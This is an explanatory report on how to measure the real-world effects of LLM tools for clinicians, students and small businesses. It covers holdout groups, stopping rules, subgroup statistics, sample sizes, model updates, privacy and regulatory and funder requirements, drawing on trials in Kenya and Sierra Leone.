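Suppose a health ministry wants to give an LLM tool to 600 clinicians. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before release, reviewers rate a sample of each clinician's recent records. This is the clinician's baseline performance.
2. A lottery gives 300 clinicians the tool now and 300 the tool in six months. Those who wait are the holdout group.
3. Staff draw patients at random from both groups' registers and phone them two weeks after the visit.
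4. A visiting doctor examines a few hundred of these patients again, without knowing what the tool advised or whether the clinician had it.
5. Before the first clinician logs in, the ministry publishes the results that would make it stop the tool, change it for some clinicians or extend it to everyone.

The baseline has to describe how users performed before the release, because the tool may change their performance afterwards. A farming service could ask users about their last few harvests, and a tutoring service could give a short test.

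Keeping the holdout group away from the tool takes some effort. In the Penda trial, a software error briefly gave AI Consult to some officers who were supposed to work without it, and 306 patients saw officers from both groups, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In Sierra Leone, the schools' field monitors watched for mixing between the groups and recorded only two cases, both of a student sitting in on part of another class's lesson. Mixing usually makes the two groups' results more alike. Google points out that this would make a tutor's benefit look smaller, but it would also make a harmful tool look safer.

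A service can use holdouts again after the first release. An April 2026 update in the AEA RCT Registry adds a second randomization to the Kenyan FarmerChat trial, which splits the 300 villages that get the app into three groups of 100. In the first group, Digital Green will introduce the app to more farmers. In the second, farmers will meet to share experiences and give Digital Green feedback. The third will get nothing extra. The trial can then test whether the feedback sessions help farmers, as well as whether the app does.

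Phoning a random sample works only if most people answer. When a patient didn't answer, the Penda trial's assistants called again every day, and they lost contact with only 90 patients. But the trial had excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls, so it could not measure results for patients without a phone.

Home visits to a few of the people who didn't answer follow-up calls can partly fix this. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients answer and 2% of them are still ill. Staff visit a random 40 of the other 400 and find four ill, or 10%. The estimate for all 1,000 is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, more than twice the 2% estimated from the calls alone.

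The second examination can be much smaller because it looks for common problems. If clinicians leave an important symptom out of 20% of their notes, 300 examinations would measure that share to within about 4.5 percentage points.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An independent safety board reviewed the Penda trial's results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The trial had no rule for stopping early if the results showed a clear benefit.

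An early review like this can catch only large harms. With 500 patients in each group and a normal failure rate of 2%, it would reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 5%. A board therefore has good reason to read individual cases as well as compare rates.

Frequent reviews raise the risk of a false alarm. If a ministry checks the results five times and stops the tool whenever the difference passes the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a tool that has no effect. It can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at the early reviews.

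The rule should cover each group as well as the average. For example, the ministry could decide to withdraw the tool from clinicians with low baseline ratings if the 95% interval for the effect on their patients includes only harmful values. A rule based on the average alone would have let the Kenyan business assistant continue, because its average effect was close to zero.

### Estimating who gains

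One equation can estimate the average effect and how it varies with baseline performance:

**Y = a + bT + cB + dTB**

Y is the outcome, such as a test score. T is 1 for people with access to the tool and 0 for the others. B is baseline performance, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The four numbers to estimate are:

- a: the outcome for an average user without the tool
- b: the tool's effect on an average user
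- c: how much better a user who starts one SD higher does without the tool
- d: how much the tool's effect changes for each extra SD of baseline performance

The effect on a user is b + dB. If d is positive, stronger users gain more, and if it is negative, weaker users gain more. The reverse is true if a high Y is bad, as with treatment failures.

In Sierra Leone, where b was 0.250 and d was 0.195, Google estimates c at 0.187. In ordinary classrooms, two students in the same school and grade who start one SD above and one SD below average would finish 2 × 0.187 = 0.37 SD apart. In classrooms with Gemini, they would finish 2 × (0.187 + 0.195) = 0.76 SD apart, about twice as far.

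The equation assumes that the effect changes linearly with users' initial strength, which analysts can check by estimating the effect separately for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds. It also can't show why stronger users gain more, because initial strength, unlike access to the tool, isn't assigned at random.

T should record whether a person was given access to the tool, even if they never open it. People who choose to use it a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing these groups would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed.

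### False findings from many groups

An analyst who compares enough groups will find a difference somewhere. If a tool affects everyone equally, each comparison still has a 5% chance of looking significant. With 20 unrelated comparisons, the chance of at least one false finding is

**1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%**

The simplest protection against false positives is to name a few groups in advance and correct for the number of comparisons. Otis and colleagues compared the business assistant's effects by baseline performance, gender and earlier ChatGPT use, and got p-values of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.52. They corrected these with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The corrected values are 0.01 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.03, 0.24 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.36 and 0.52 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.52, so the difference by baseline performance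 remains statistically significant.

In another result, the assistant seemed to affect how owners managed their time, with a p-value of 0.04. But this was one of seven measures of how the assistant might work, and the p-value corrected for multiple comparisons is 0.30. A report that mentioned only time management would have presented what could easily be chance as a discovery.

Google planned to report the tutor's effect separately for five areas of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, but dropped this because the tests had too few questions on each. To get results for each group or topic, a service has to collect enough data on each from the start.

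### Regression to the mean

People who score unusually badly once tend to score closer to average the next time, because a very low score is often partly due to bad luck. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make a useless tool appear to help weak users a lot.

In the Sierra Leone estimates, a student in an ordinary classroom who started one SD below others in the same school and grade finished only 0.187 SD below them on average. This apparent gain of 0.81 SD, made without any tutor, is more than three times Gemini's estimated effect on an average student. Some weak students may really have caught up, but much of the change probably reflects bad luck on the first test. A developer who gave a tutor only to weak students and compared their scores before and after would have credited the tutor with the full 0.81 SD.

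A holdout group solves this, because its weak users drift towards the average in the same way. But a noisy baseline also hides unevenness, and a holdout group doesn't fix that. If half of the variation in B is luck, the estimate of d will be only about half its true size. Averaging several measurements reduces the noise. If luck accounts for half the variation in a single survey, it accounts for a quarter in an average of three, which is how many surveys Otis and colleagues ran before their trial.

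The same drift affects groups that an analyst picks because their results look best. The district with the largest apparent benefit out of 30 probably had some good luck, so its apparent benefit is likely to be smaller in the next round.

### Searching for groups with machine learning

Analysts may not know in advance which users a tool will harm. A combination of characteristics could define the harmed group, such as new clinicians in clinics without a laboratory. The causal forest, a common machine-learning method, can search for such groups. It repeatedly splits users by characteristics recorded before the release, looking for splits that separate users the tool affects a lot from those it affects little.

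A search like this will also find patterns in noise, so analysts have to test the result on other users:

1. Split the users at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to build a model that predicts the tool's effect from a user's characteristics.
3. Apply it to the second half and sort those users into quarters, from the smallest predicted effect to the largest.
4. Within each quarter, compare the users who got the tool with those who didn't.

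If the bottom quarter really does worse with the tool, the developer has found a group to investigate. If the four effects are about the same, the predictions were probably noise, or the real differences were too small to detect.

Splitting the users this way makes the estimates less precise. Each quarter of the second half contains an eighth of all users, so its estimate has nearly three times the error of the overall average. Swapping the halves and combining the results reduces the error to about twice that of the overall average. In a trial with 640 business owners, such a search could find only very large differences, but it could reveal a lot in an app with 100,000 users and a good holdout group. The search also can't use characteristics that nobody recorded, so if the service never asked about savings, the results can't show that the tool hurts people who have none.

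### How many people to follow up

The number depends on how rare the outcome is and how small a change matters. Let p₁ be the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which researchers call power. For a rise in treatment failures from 2.0% to 2.5%, the formula gives

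**7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 13,800 patients per group**

This assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. Patients who see the same clinician are all affected by that clinician's strengths and habits, so each extra one adds less information. If m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 91 patients per clinician, about the average in the Penda trial, and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 26,000 patients and 288 clinicians, which is why the invented ministry needs nearly all of its 600 clinicians.

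| Rise in failures to detect | Patients per group if unrelated | With 91 patients per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 26,200 |
| 2.0% to 3.0% | 3,800 | 7,300 |
| 2.0% to 4.0% | 1,100 | 2,200 |

The Penda researchers used a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.006. Correlations this small are hard to guess in advance but greatly affect the plan.

Following the same clinicians for longer helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from 51 clinicians provides only as much information as 51 ÷ 0.01 = 5,100 unrelated patients. A network of Penda's size could not reliably detect a half-point rise this way, however long it followed them. Staged release can partly overcome this limit, because each waiting clinician eventually works both without and with the tool. Analysts can then compare the two periods, though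 they would have to allow for seasonal changes in illness.

Detecting a change in a more frequent outcome takes far fewer people. Detecting a fall in the treatment error rate from 57% to 50% would take about 800 reviewed visits per group if the visits were statistically independent. But a service that measures only errors could miss the failure in the last row of the first table.

Differences between groups are harder to detect than average effects. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether the tool affects two equal halves of its patients differently. Each half has half the sample, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect. Subtracting one effect from the other adds the two variances, which doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample. That is roughly 55,000 patients per group if the patients are unrelated,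 or 105,000 if the halves are patients of two different kinds of clinician.

The requirement is smaller when both kinds of user share a clinician or teacher, because that person's influence on both largely cancels out. In Sierra Leone, the margin of error for d was about half that for b because each classroom had both strong and weak students.

Large differences between groups are also easier to detect. If a tool raises failures by one point in half of the patients and not at all in the other half, the difference is twice the average effect, and the same sample size is enough to detect either. In the Kenyan business trial, the difference between weak and strong owners was several times the average effect, so the researchers could detect it even though they could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

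### When the model changes during the study

Google updated Gemini on 18 November 2025, six weeks into the nine-week trial in Sierra Leone. It could have kept the old version for these students, but chose to let them use whatever version an ordinary classroom would have had. The measured gain therefore reflects both versions. No analysis can separate their effects, because every classroom with Gemini switched at the same time and took the final test only once.

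The conversation logs give no sign of a sudden change in the tutor's style:

| Week | Gemini's messages that asked guiding questions | Messages that gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10–16 November | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| 17–23 November (update) | 79.9% | 0.9% |
| 24–30 November | 80.9% | 0.4% |
| 1–5 December | 74.2% | 2.2% |

This is mildly reassuring, but a model can explain fractions better or worse while asking the same number of questions. The classifier was also another Gemini model.

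The Penda trial used a single release of GPT-4o, so its result is easier to interpret but was out of date sooner. Its researchers describe it as a benchmark for one point in time. Google's approach may be more relevant to a ministry that will use whichever model is current, as long as the ministry keeps measuring results.

A service could handle updates in three ways. It could record the version behind every answer, which takes almost no effort. It could rerun a fixed set of local cases on each new version, which might catch an obvious fault, such as a wrong drug dose, before users see it. And it could give the new version to a random half of its users for the first few weeks. Comparing two versions would probably take more users than comparing a tool with no tool, because the difference is probably smaller, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

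Many services won't have enough users for that comparison, or their supplier may withdraw the old version too soon. A rolling holdout is more practical. Each month, the service randomly assigns newly registered clinicians to start either immediately or three months later, so there is always a small comparison group for the current model.

### Cost, privacy and withholding a useful tool

Measuring results can cost far more than running the model. If each completed follow-up cost $2 (an invented figure), following 26,200 patients in each of two groups, one with the tool and one without, would cost about $105,000. Running the model for the group with the tool would cost about $1,050 at the Penda trial's $0.04 per patient.

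A national programme could still afford that. Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), which funds studies of AI tools used by frontline health workers, offers up to $1 million for early studies lasting 3 to 12 months and up to $3 million for impact evaluations lasting 12 to 24 months (*Request for Proposals*, 2026). A small developer could share a study with others that use the same model. It could also look only for large harms. Detecting a doubling of failures from 2% to 4% would cost under $9,000 at the same invented price, plus the cost of staff and the second examiner.

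Privacy is a harder objection, because measuring results for each group requires linking each person's characteristics to their use of the tool and their later outcome. Google automatically removed identifying details from the Sierra Leone conversations before analysing them. This and the shared devices protected the students, but they also meant Google could not tell what the tutor had done differently for those who gained little.

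A service can keep the link while limiting who can see it. An independent research team could hold the phone numbers and give the developer only coded records, with no results for very small groups. Penda removed patients' names, contact details and national identification numbers before its records reached the model, and told patients in the trial that clinicians might use an AI tool. Follow-up calls can still be dangerous on some subjects. A woman who asked about domestic violence may not want a call at home, so the service should first ask for permission and a safe time to call, and accept that it will know less about such cases.

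People in the holdout group may resent waiting for a tool that seems to help. In Sierra Leone, 11 teachers asked for more students to have Gemini, and one recalled telling the others, "Patience, patience. This is the first phase." But their enthusiasm was not evidence of whether the tutor worked. In the Kenyan business trial, the weaker owners would have been better off waiting.

Few services can train everyone in the same week, so some people have to wait anyway. Choosing who waits by lottery is at least as fair as starting with the capital city or the clinics whose managers ask first. The holdout can be small, since 13,800 people are less than 5% of a service with 300,000 unrelated users. The objection to making people wait becomes strong once there is good evidence that the tool prevents serious harm to people like them. The ministry should then release it to everyone and compare versions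 of it instead.

### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly discussed this kind of monitoring without requiring it. The World Health Organization (WHO) went furthest in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images or other data as well as text. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO advises governments to require independent audits after release when such a model is used on a large scale. The auditors should publish separate results for different types of user, for example by age, race or disability. Governments can decide whether to follow this guidance.

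The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks what developers measure after release, what result should prompt a closer investigation, and how they protect patients' privacy. It states that it proposes no policy.

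In January 2026, by contrast, the FDA eased its oversight of software that advises clinicians, aiming to encourage adoption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). According to the National Law Review, such software is now probably exempt from device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to assess it. A tool like AI Consult might well qualify, although its red alerts could count as urgent instructions, which the agency still regulates.

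The FDA then asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. The paper's options for monitoring include regular retests against fixed thresholds, clinicians' review of sampled inputs and outputs, and checks for declining performance, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The paper also notes that a model's developer may change the model without a request from the device maker. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. That could speed up access to useful tools, but it would be a bad exchange if the monitoring checked only answer quality. None of these three monitoring options would have shown that Penda's patients did not clearly recover better.

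These rules have had little practical effect on generative AI so far. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA does not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. American rules also don't apply to a clinic in Nairobi. Kenya's regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national research commission, so Penda faced more scrutiny for measuring the tool's effects than for using it.

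### What funders and AI companies have done

Funders have paid for more of the evidence than regulators have. In February 2026 the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome committed $60 million to EVAH. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a count of 86 randomized trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. PATH, whose programme includes the Penda trial in Kenya and others in Nigeria and Rwanda, plans to publish local questions and answers from all three countries so that others can test their models.

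Evaluations funded by EVAH should measure health outcomes, costs and workload, and report results by gender, age, geography or other sensitive characteristics. At least 80% of each grant must go to organizations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The scheme excludes tools that patients use directly and chatbots that are separate from health workers' routines. It therefore doesn't cover people who ask ChatGPT at home about a child's fever, although no clinician checks the advice they get.

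Neither WHO's examples nor EVAH's list includes baseline performance. In both the Kenyan business trial and the Sierra Leone trial, the effect differed clearly by baseline performance but not by gender. A developer could therefore report results for every group on either list and still miss who was losing out. A short test or a rating of past work at sign-up would measure baseline performance and cost little compared with the rest of an evaluation.

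Google is running randomized trials of its tutor in several countries, with analysis plans registered in advance, and says it will publish short reports as the trials finish. It says it wants students who start behind to gain most, the opposite of what happened in Sierra Leone. In future trials it intends to connect what the tutor did with what individual students learned, which would require solving the problem of shared devices. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult, but had no part in designing or analysing the randomized trial. These efforts are voluntary, and a company can choose which products, countries and groups of users to study.
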